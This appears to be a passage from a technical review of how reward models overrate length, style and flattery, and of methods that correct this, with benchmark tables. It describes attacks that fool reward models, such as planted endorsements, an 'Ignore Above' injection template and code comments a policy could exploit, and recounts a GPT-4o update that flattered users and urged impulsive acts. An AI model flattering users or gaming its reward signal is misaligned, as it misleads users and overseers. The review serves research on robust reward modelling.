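| Bias fitting, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 80.7 → 73.6 | 56.9 → 65.7 | 70.1 → 69.8 |
| Bias fitting, Gemma2-9B | 58% | 80.9 → 69.1 | 47.6 → 66.4 | 66.4 → 67.3 |

All three models became less accurate on pairs where the longer response won and more accurate on pairs where the shorter one won, so the overall change depends on how many of each the test set contains. ODIN's accuracy fell 4.4 points on the 66% of pairs where the longer response won and rose 6.1 points on the other 34%, a net loss of just under a point. If the longer response had won fewer than about 58% of the test pairs, ODIN would have been more accurate than the ordinary model. The two overall changes from bias fitting,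 −0.4 and +0.9, are small enough to be due to chance.

Both groups also tested whether the change improved a policy's responses. At similar response lengths, eight students preferred responses from policies trained with ODIN to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. With bias fitting, best-of-8 sampling from the Qwen model chose shorter responses (125 tokens instead of 148), and GPT-4 preferred them to a fixed reference 76.4% of the time, up from 73.8%.

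ODIN did far better when the longer response was preferred, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. One reason may be that its penalty compares responses to different prompts. A score can be unrelated to length across prompts and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Another possible reason is that the longer answer is often better.

Zhao and colleagues raise this second possibility as a limitation of their method. People tend to rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief and vague one, and users sometimes ask for a detailed answer. Suppose someone wants to compare two mortgages. A response that covers the interest, the fees and the cost of early repayment will be longer than one that covers only the interest, and people will prefer it because it covers more. If a reward model's scores must be unrelated to length,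 it has to undervalue either this response or long responses elsewhere.

Bias fitting lowered accuracy on pairs the longer response won, by 7 points in one model and 12 in the other. That loss may therefore include both pairs the ordinary model got right only because it favored length and pairs it got right because the longer response was better. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the first kind. The improved outputs are consistent with that explanation, but the accuracy figures would be the same if some of the loss came from the second kind.

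### A length bias the labels may not have taught

The labels discussed so far favored longer responses. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on a Skywork dataset where the preferred responses are shorter on average, at 623 tokens against 707 for the rejected ones (both counts include the prompt). The model's scores for responses in RM-Bench, a benchmark of chat, math, code and safety questions, still had a correlation of 0.533 with length. If the labels don't favor longer responses, a reward model can stop favoring them without losing anything that would help it predict the labels.

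The averages don't rule out that the labels reward length. If the preferred response were 50 tokens longer in three pairs and 500 tokens shorter in a fourth, the rejected responses would be about 88 tokens longer on average, even though the longer response was preferred three times out of four. The share of pairs in which the longer response was preferred would be a better guide. The correlation also doesn't prove that length itself raised the scores, because longer responses tend to have more detail and formatting too.

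Li and colleagues removed the bias with a method they call DIR. A small classifier predicts which of two responses is longer from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of them. They train the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times an estimate of how much these representations reveal about length. The estimate uses mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent, so it can detect relations that a correlation would miss.

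With λ = 1, the correlation with length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. RewardBench accuracy was higher at this setting than at any of the six others tested, between 0.1 and 10, so removing a little of the length bias seems not to have reduced accuracy. At λ = 10 the correlation was lower still, but RewardBench accuracy dropped sharply. On RM-Bench, the strongest setting did slightly better overall, because it gained more on pairs where style is misleading than it lost on pairs where style helps.

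In another experiment they planted the bias themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and added pairs in which a response in bold type or in the form of a list was preferred to a plain one for no good reason. The added pairs made up about 2% of the training data. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

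Planted bad labels, about 2% of the data, had created a flaw that a policy could exploit on almost any prompt. On data with the same mix of labels, a reward model that unlearned only that flaw would lose at most about 2 points of accuracy. On RewardBench, DIR raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three of the four parts, but accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 98.3% to 93.0%. The planted labels can't account for a 5.3-point drop, so DIR probably also removed some useful information.

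### Models that learned to dislike length

Developers can also address length bias before training by selecting comparisons in which longer responses have no advantage. Several recent reward models were trained on data selected this way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models still have a length bias. For a set of school math problems, a language model wrote a correct solution (about 171 words), an incorrect one (about 184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (about 477 words). An unbiased reward model should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

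None of the five reward models they tested did so. The oldest, based on a language model called DeBERTa, performed no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths but often picked the correct solution once it was padded, presumably because of the padding. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Padding lowered the correct solution's score so much that the shorter, incorrect one often scored higher. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to the curated training data. The explanation is plausible, but a proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the curation.

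One of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper was written, so the benchmark doesn't reliably detect this kind of bias. The model's scores tended to rise with length on the benchmark's own responses (rank correlation 0.27), even though it penalized extra length in correct solutions. Training it until the overall correlation reached zero, as ODIN does, could well have made that penalty larger.

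The remedy, which Fein and colleagues call mechanistic reward shaping, needs no retraining. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, the vector h. A final layer with weights w then computes the score as w·h. Fein and colleagues average h over the padded correct solutions, subtract the average over the unpadded ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for padding. They then replace h with

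h′ = h − (p·h)p

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. Moving a response along this direction no longer changes its score. The same step can therefore take away the bonus for length in the DeBERTa model and the penalty in the newer ones. On the benchmark responses, the DeBERTa model's rank correlation with length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while that of the Skywork model rose from 0.27 to 0.31.

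Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but they tested only whether the loss was smaller than 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the test can't rule out a real loss of 0.8 points. When they instead removed a direction for expressions of uncertainty, mean accuracy stayed at 70.1%.

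The length correction also helped the reward models select responses. In best-of-64 sampling on math problems, the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general instructions, four of the five models selected better responses, as measured by a length-corrected win rate. The correction for these instructions used a new direction computed from similar prompts instead of the one from the math problems, so developers may need a separate direction for each kind of task.

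### Editing the final layer

Removing p from h has the same effect on the score as removing it from the weights, because

w·h′ = (w − (p·w)p)·h

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights and removes several directions at once. The directions come from RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs built for the paper. In each pair, one response is good and the other has a specific flaw that might fool a reward model, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning, or a confident tone where the good response had a necessary caveat. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the good responses, a language model introduced the flaws while keeping length and structure nearly the same, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from existing tests. After some pairs were set aside for finding the directions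 and tuning the method, 967 were left for testing.

For each reward model, they choose the three or four kinds of flaw that fool it most often. Within each kind, they take only the pairs in which the model scored the flawed response higher, and they average the difference between the two vectors h. The resulting directions partly overlap, so they compute a set of perpendicular directions that span the same space. If P is the projection onto that space, the new weights are

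w_new = w − αPw

Setting α to 1 removes these directions' effect on the reward model's score, and a larger α reverses it. At α = 2.5, for instance, a feature that used to add one point along these directions subtracts 1.5 points. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose α separately for each of the eight models, and all eight values were above 1. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the good response scored higher, before and after the edit.

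| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
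| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

On the targeted flaws, the average gain is 24 points. Fine-tuning the same models on the benchmark's training pairs mixed with ordinary preference data gained about 7. On the other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse. General accuracy, measured on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, rose by 5.3 points on average, or by 3.1 without RM-Mistral. (The text of the paper gives lower averages than its own table, 21.1 points for the targeted flaws and 2.4 for RM-Bench, and it states that all eight models improved on the other flaws.)

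These figures probably understate how much the edit reduces agreement with human preferences. Liu, Bo and colleagues took RM-Bench results into account when they chose α, so RM-Bench isn't an independent check. They also used only its hard pairs, where the wrong response tends to be more polished, which gives an advantage to a model that penalizes polish. Any loss would be more likely to appear on the easy pairs or on human votes. Even on the hard pairs, accuracy fell in some subjects. The GRM model's accuracy in math, for example, fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

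The directions seem to capture more than length. Liu, Bo and colleagues computed a separate style direction by comparing long good responses with short ones. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions in the same experiment raised it by 16.7 points.

HARVE's effect on exploitability is unknown because its evaluation did not include training a policy on any of the edited models. The benchmark shows that these models resist flaws already identified, but training would push a policy toward whatever the models still overrate. With α above 1, that could include the opposite of the original flaws, such as responses with needless caveats.

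### Flattery

Flattery is harder to remove than length because the people who label responses may like it. It is one form of sycophancy, which also includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer responses that match their beliefs, and Cheng and colleagues found slightly more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets.

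The paper's own study of three preference datasets, one of them from Chatbot Arena, complicates this. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties. The preference for validation was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so the labels reward both flattery and deserved agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in the comparisons passes into the reward model and then into the policy. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that training can make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on that bias. The proposed remedy changes the policy's training to keep it from agreeing with users more than it did before, and leaves the reward model and its accuracy unchanged.

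The effect of a fixed flattering phrase is easy to remove from a reward model. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to responses in 40% of a training set, placing it on the preferred response 70% of the time. DIR raised accuracy from 84.4% to 87.4% on unaltered test pairs, and from 82.6% to 88.6% on pairs where the phrase appeared in the rejected response. The phrase was unrelated to response quality, so removing its effect did not make the reward model less accurate.

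A bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove without side effects than a bias toward length. Fein and colleagues took questions that their reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers removed a direction for agreement, as they had for length, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. A reward model that scores all agreement lower will be wrong more often when the user is right.

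OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

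A thumbs-up is a human preference label, and a reward model that predicts it well is accurate by the usual measure. If people give a thumbs-up more often after flattery, hardening the model against flattery will make it worse at predicting thumbs-ups. The model would then agree less with users' immediate reactions, but it may come closer to what those users would want on reflection.

Testing the model on users would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the episode, reports that some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly off before its release. The company released it anyway because users had preferred it to the previous version in trials.

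## Paraphrase regularization: lower benchmark accuracy, better outputs

Most of the methods in the previous section start from a bias that developers have already identified. Developers can also train a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, without first identifying which details of wording it overrates. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tried this in *reWordBench*. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about three points, but language models acting as judges preferred the responses selected by the reward model trained this way.

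### Altering the test pairs

reWordBench consists of RewardBench pairs that the researchers altered in 28 ways. Each alteration is meant to leave the better response better, so a robust reward model should rank the pair as it did before. Nine alterations use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, math or safety.

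One template, Ignore Above, inserts the preferred response before the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore it, and leaves both responses unchanged. For example, if the prompt asks for two ocean animals, the altered version begins with "Dolphin and shark". URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, one of the top reward models on RewardBench at the time, ranked 87.0% of the original pairs correctly but only 44.1% of the altered ones, which is worse than guessing. The intended ranking is debatable, though, because a person might also mark down a response for repeating text it was told to ignore.

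In all of RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect solution puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore do well by favoring boxes without checking any math. In Swap Format, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning and answers unchanged. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which does well on RewardBench but poorly on users' votes, fell from 95.3% to 72.7%.

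The format must therefore have determined the ranking in at least 22.6% of the math pairs. If correct solutions had come in each format equally often, the model's accuracy would have been 84.0%, the average of the two figures, so the artifact raised its score by about 11 points. The artifact didn't help InternLM2-20B, which scored 94.0% before the swap and 94.9% after it.

Some of the alterations resemble what a policy might learn to do. In one, the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one. The accuracy of GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96.3% to 10.4%, so a policy could exploit such a model just by praising its own code.

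### Penalizing differences between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained their own reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations in which people rated each response on five scales instead of choosing between two. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model, paraphrased every response. If we treat the five ratings as one, the loss for a single response is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

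where x is the prompt, y the response, ỹ its paraphrase, s the human rating and r the reward model's score. The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose people rated a response 3.0, and the model gives it 3.2 but gives the paraphrase 2.8. The first term is 0.04. With α = 10, the value in the main experiments, the second is 1.6, so training will mostly work on closing the gap between the two scores.

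This can lower accuracy, because rewording a response may change things that people care about. Suppose a feature with variance 1 predicts the rating with weight b, independently of everything else, and its values in the original and the paraphrase have a correlation of ρ. The weight that minimizes the loss is then

b / (1 + 2α(1 − ρ))

With α = 10, a feature that every paraphrase preserves (ρ = 1) keeps its full weight, but a feature with ρ = 0.9 keeps only a third. A paraphrase will usually preserve whether an answer names the right country, but it may only partly preserve concise phrasing or a pleasant tone. The reward model will then give these features too little weight, even if people's ratings depend on them. They resemble the weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which predict the label but don't withstand an adversary.

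For comparison, the researchers trained another model with the paraphrases as extra examples. Each paraphrase got the original response's rating, and the loss had no separate penalty for inconsistent scores.

### The cost in accuracy

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. Each of the last three columns averages over all the alterations that apply to its part of RewardBench.

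| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs: ordinary model | Original: paraphrases added | Original: regularized | Altered pairs: ordinary model | Altered: paraphrases added | Altered: regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |

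Regularization lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four parts, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. It raised accuracy on altered pairs by 3 to 4 points in every part except Safety, where accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

Adding the paraphrases as training examples without the penalty lowered average accuracy on original pairs by about two thirds as much as regularization did. Much of the drop may therefore come from training on machine-written paraphrases rather than from the penalty. Chat is the exception, where accuracy fell 0.6 points with the added paraphrases and 3.1 points with regularization.

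The researchers also varied α and reported the results for Ignore Above:

| α | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 85.5 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| Ignore Above | 28.2 | 37.0 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 65.8 | 72.0 |

Accuracy on the original pairs drops by 3.1 points at α = 1 and stays at about that level at α = 10, while accuracy on the altered pairs rises by almost 29 points between those two settings. The lack of a further drop on the original pairs is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which predicts that a feature with ρ = 0.9 would keep 83% of its weight at α = 1 and only 33% at α = 10. Perhaps few of the features that help on RewardBench are that sensitive to paraphrasing.

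Chance differences between training runs may also hide the trend. Original accuracy rises by 2.5 points between α = 3 and α = 5, which suggests that these differences are fairly large. The accuracy losses also seem to be measured against a single ordinary model. If that model's training run turned out well by chance, all five losses are overstated, though it would take a lot of luck to explain a loss at every setting.

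### Responses chosen by the regularized model

To see whether the regularized model was more useful, Wu and colleagues used both models to select responses by best-of-64 sampling, on the RewardBench prompts and on 3,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions. They also fine-tuned the starting language model on the responses each reward model had selected for UltraFeedback prompts, then sampled one response per RewardBench prompt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the results. The regularized model's responses won more often than the ordinary model's in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. They also beat the starting model's responses 60% to 80% of the time.

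Because language models tend to favor longer responses when they act as judges, the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs of responses that differed by at most three tokens. The regularized model's win rates were then lower:

| Judge | Best-of-64, RewardBench prompts | Best-of-64, UltraFeedback prompts | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50% | 54% | 47% |

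The average is 53%. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so its standard error is 3 to 5 points, and the advantage could be close to zero. The Llama judge favored the regularized model more than the Qwen judge did in all three settings. Llama also wrote the training paraphrases, so its preference may partly reflect what the regularized model learned from them. A comparison with human judges would settle this.

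Still, a reward model that was about three points less accurate on RewardBench chose responses that were at least as good, and probably slightly better. The experiment provides less evidence about exploitability under heavy optimization, because best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 3.2. In a later study of adversarial training, paraphrase training gave only weak protection.

### Was the lost accuracy overfitting?

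Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on RewardBench partly reflects overfitting, and that accuracy on the altered pairs is a better guide to quality. They give the extreme case of a reward model that has memorized the benchmark, which could rank every original pair correctly and every altered pair incorrectly. If the ordinary model scored higher on RewardBench for a similar reason, the accuracy that the regularized model lost mattered little.

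The results for existing reward models support part of this argument. Swap Format shows that several of them benefit from an artifact. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the ten public models by 8 to 16 points, compared with about 7 points for GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge. The best of the seven models that output a score lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

But these models come from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and their developers had a reason to tune them to the benchmark. The model that lost accuracy here was trained on HelpSteer2, and the researchers don't report its result on Swap Format. It could still have favored boxed answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% after the swap, so a model can develop this preference without being tuned as a reward model for the leaderboard.

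Even so, the artifact can't explain most of the loss. It affects only the math pairs, which are 447 of the 1,431 pairs in Reasoning. If favoring boxes had added 11 points to accuracy on those pairs, as it did for the Skywork model, unlearning it would lower Reasoning accuracy by about 3.5 points. That could explain all of the 1.7-point loss in Reasoning, but Reasoning had the smallest loss of the four parts and accounts for only about a quarter of the correct rankings lost to regularization. Wu and colleagues identify no comparable artifact in the other three parts.

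The higher accuracy on altered pairs doesn't show whether regularization reduces agreement with human preferences, either. Like an adversarially trained image classifier, a reward model could stop using features that really are predictive. It would then rank text full of typos and stray quotation marks more accurately, but ordinary text less accurately.

Paraphrased pairs are a better test, because they are fluent text whose exact wording isn't in the benchmark. Subtracting each model's reported drop under paraphrasing from its original accuracy gives these estimates:

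| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs: ordinary → regularized | Paraphrased pairs: ordinary → regularized |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 88.6 → 89.1 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 64.0 → 60.0 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 72.8 → 75.0 |

The Safety estimates are rougher because the jailbreak alterations leave out some Safety pairs, which affects the average. In Chat, the ordinary model's lead disappears once the wording changes, as it would if that model had overfit to the wording. In Chat Hard, the lead is almost as large as before, even though the regularized model had trained on paraphrases by the same language model that did the rewording. The regularized model therefore seems to have a real loss of accuracy there. Some Chat Hard pairs differ subtly, for example in whether the response follows the instruction exactly, and a paraphrase can easily blur such differences. A model that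 learns to ignore what paraphrasing changes may then miss them.

Safety is the only part where the regularized model did worse than the ordinary model on the altered pairs overall. It still became more robust there, since its accuracy fell by 5.8 points under alteration, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary model, and by 3.9 points under paraphrasing, compared with 11.8. It ended up behind because it scored 5.7 points lower than the ordinary model on the original pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model didn't learn to be robust on Safety because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. But they acknowledge that HelpSteer2 has no explicit code or math examples either, and accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs rose.

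The missing safety examples could also matter because a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 must get most of its ability to recognize a proper refusal from the language model it started as. If training on paraphrases weakens that ability, nothing in the data restores it. This would fit the result for the model trained with added paraphrases but no penalty, which lost 4.8 points in Safety. Adding safety examples to the training data would be a simple way to test this explanation.

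### Correcting scores without retraining

A newer approach, from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. It first looks for wording changes that reverse a correct ranking. In one attack, an algorithm finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the score, and GPT-4o rewrites them while trying to preserve the meaning. These steps are repeated up to 15 times. Another attack adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", to the worse one.

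On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the paraphrases reversed 41.0% of the rankings that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had got right, and the added phrases reversed 36.0%. Some of the paraphrases may have changed more than the wording. In a published example, a response that began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which a person could reasonably like less.

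The corrections use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal representation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features that the attacks activate most strongly. Residual correction adds a small learned adjustment, based on all the features, to the original score. The adjustment is trained to restore the right ranking on altered pairs, with a penalty for any adjustment on unaltered ones.

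The table shows the effect on accuracy on RewardBench 2, and how many of the reversed rankings each method restored on the harmlessness data.

| Skywork-V2 model and attack | RewardBench 2 before | After steering | After residual correction | Restored by steering | Restored by residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases | 87.0 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added phrases | 87.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 25.2% | 81.3% |
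| Qwen3-4B, paraphrases | 83.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, added phrases | 83.0 | 57.9 | 82.6 | 60.5% | 95.2% |

Feature steering lowered the Llama model's accuracy by more than 5 points and the Qwen model's by more than 23. Most of this drop may come from the autoencoder rather than the suppressed features, because steering replaces the model's internal representation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and the autoencoder was trained only on Anthropic's conversations. With steering against paraphrases, the Llama model's accuracy on precise instruction following fell from 61.2% to 40.0%, while its accuracy on safety, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, rose slightly. On another reward model, suppressing 200 random features lowered accuracy about as much as suppressing the selected ones.

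Residual correction barely changed accuracy on RewardBench 2. It restored most of the rankings that the added phrases had reversed, including 68.7% for the Llama model on phrases the correction hadn't trained on, but far fewer of those reversed by paraphrasing. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that paraphrasing shifts features that are harder to separate from a response's legitimate content. A reward model can ignore an endorsement at the end of a response without losing accuracy, because the endorsement has no bearing on the response's quality, but the response's wording is often part of what people are judging.

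## Batch sum-to-zero regularization: accuracy lost on easy pairs and gained on hard ones

Developers can also restrain a reward model's scores directly, without listing biases or writing paraphrases. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch centered on zero. They tested it on a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness. The strongest penalty left overall accuracy at 70%, but accuracy fell by 6.5 points where style favored the correct response and rose by 7.9 points where style favored the wrong one.

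### Why scores drift apart

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps shrinking as the gap between two scores grows, so training pushes the scores apart long after the ranking is right. The score is w·h, where h is the response's vector, so a reward model can widen the gap just by making h larger, without learning anything new about the responses. Hong and colleagues found that this makes the size of h vary too much, and they consider this the main reason reward models do poorly on unfamiliar text.

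The same loss may also favor conspicuous differences over subtle ones. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the final layer's update for a pair has size

(1 − P) × ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. Suppose the model is equally wrong about two pairs. One contrasts a formatted essay with a one-line reply, and the other contrasts two programs that differ by a single bug. If the vectors in the first pair are ten times as far apart, that pair causes an update ten times as large. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

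The penalty of Hong and colleagues, batch sum-to-zero regularization, adds this term to the loss:

λ × (mean score of all responses in the batch)²

A pair with scores of +10 and −10 adds nothing to the mean, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the gap between two responses. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the penalty equals λ(μ² + v/B), where μ is the mean score over all the data and v is the variance of the pairs' average scores. So it mainly centers the scores on zero, and more weakly discourages scoring both responses to a prompt very high or both very low.

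### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Hong and colleagues first measured accuracy against a gold reward model, ArmoRM. Their data came from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models. They trained reward models on two of the responses to each of 51,200 prompts and tested them in four conditions:

- Familiar prompts and familiar sources: the other two responses to the training prompts.
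- New prompts and familiar sources: responses from the same pool to prompts kept out of training.
- Familiar prompts and new sources: responses to the training prompts from four language models outside the pool.
- New prompts and new sources: responses from those four models to the other prompts.

The table compares the accuracy of ordinary reward models with that of penalized ones (λ = 0.001). For the last three conditions, the paper reports Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, which the table converts to accuracy using (1 + τ)/2.

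| Starting model | Both familiar | New prompts | New sources | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.02 points and raised it on other data by up to 1.2 points. New prompts barely affected the accuracy of the ordinary models, but responses from new sources lowered it by 3 to 6 points. The penalty recovered only a small part of that loss, which matters because a policy in training is itself a new source.

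Hong and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint by normalizing the scores so that the size of h no longer affected them. Accuracy on familiar data fell by 2.2 to 3.4 points, and the models did worse than ordinary ones in every condition. The size of h apparently carries some information about which response is better.

ArmoRM always gives the same pair the same label, so this experiment leaves out the disagreements that make human preferences hard to predict. Xie and colleagues tested the penalty on a mixture of existing preference datasets, using their own ordinary model for comparison. Average RewardBench accuracy was 72.25% without the penalty and 72.23% with it. Accuracy fell by one point on reasoning and rose by one on safety, and both changes could be due to chance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar penalty in *BaseReward*, on reward models that judge answers about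 images as well as text, but left it out of their recommended recipe.

### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

Hong and colleagues used RM-Bench to test how the penalty affected reliance on style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this reliance with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

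The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, math and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o rewrote every response so that it exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat part, the concise correct responses average 40 tokens and the formatted ones 423. Each prompt then gives nine comparisons:

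| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct, formatted | easy | easy | normal |

In easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in hard pairs the wrong one does, and in normal pairs the styles match. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three, but most don't. Of the 20 best models that Liu and colleagues tested, 13 did worse than guessing on the hard pairs.

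### What the average hides

Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a Skywork preference dataset with three strengths of the penalty:

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The penalty shrank the difference between easy and hard accuracy from 40.6 points to 26.2, so the reward model relied on style about a third less. The last column alone does not show this effect.

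The strongest penalty left average accuracy about the same, although less reliance on style should have raised it. Without the penalty, accuracy was 14.4 points higher on easy pairs than on normal ones but 26.2 points lower on hard pairs, so style pulled the average 3.9 points below accuracy on normal pairs. The strongest penalty narrowed that gap to 2.5 points, but normal accuracy itself fell by 1.5 points. Both responses in a normal pair have the same style, so relying less on style can't explain that drop. The reward model seems to have become slightly worse at judging content, although with 1,327 prompts a 1.5-point change could also be chance.

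RM-Bench gives the three kinds of pair equal weight, but real preference data may contain them in different proportions. Among pairs that differ in style, the strongest penalty lowers accuracy by 6.5 points on easy ones and raises it by 7.9 on hard ones, so the two effects cancel out when 55% are easy. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, the longer response won 56% to 63% of the time. If style favored the preferred response that often, the penalty would lower accuracy on these pairs by 0.2 to 1.2 points overall.

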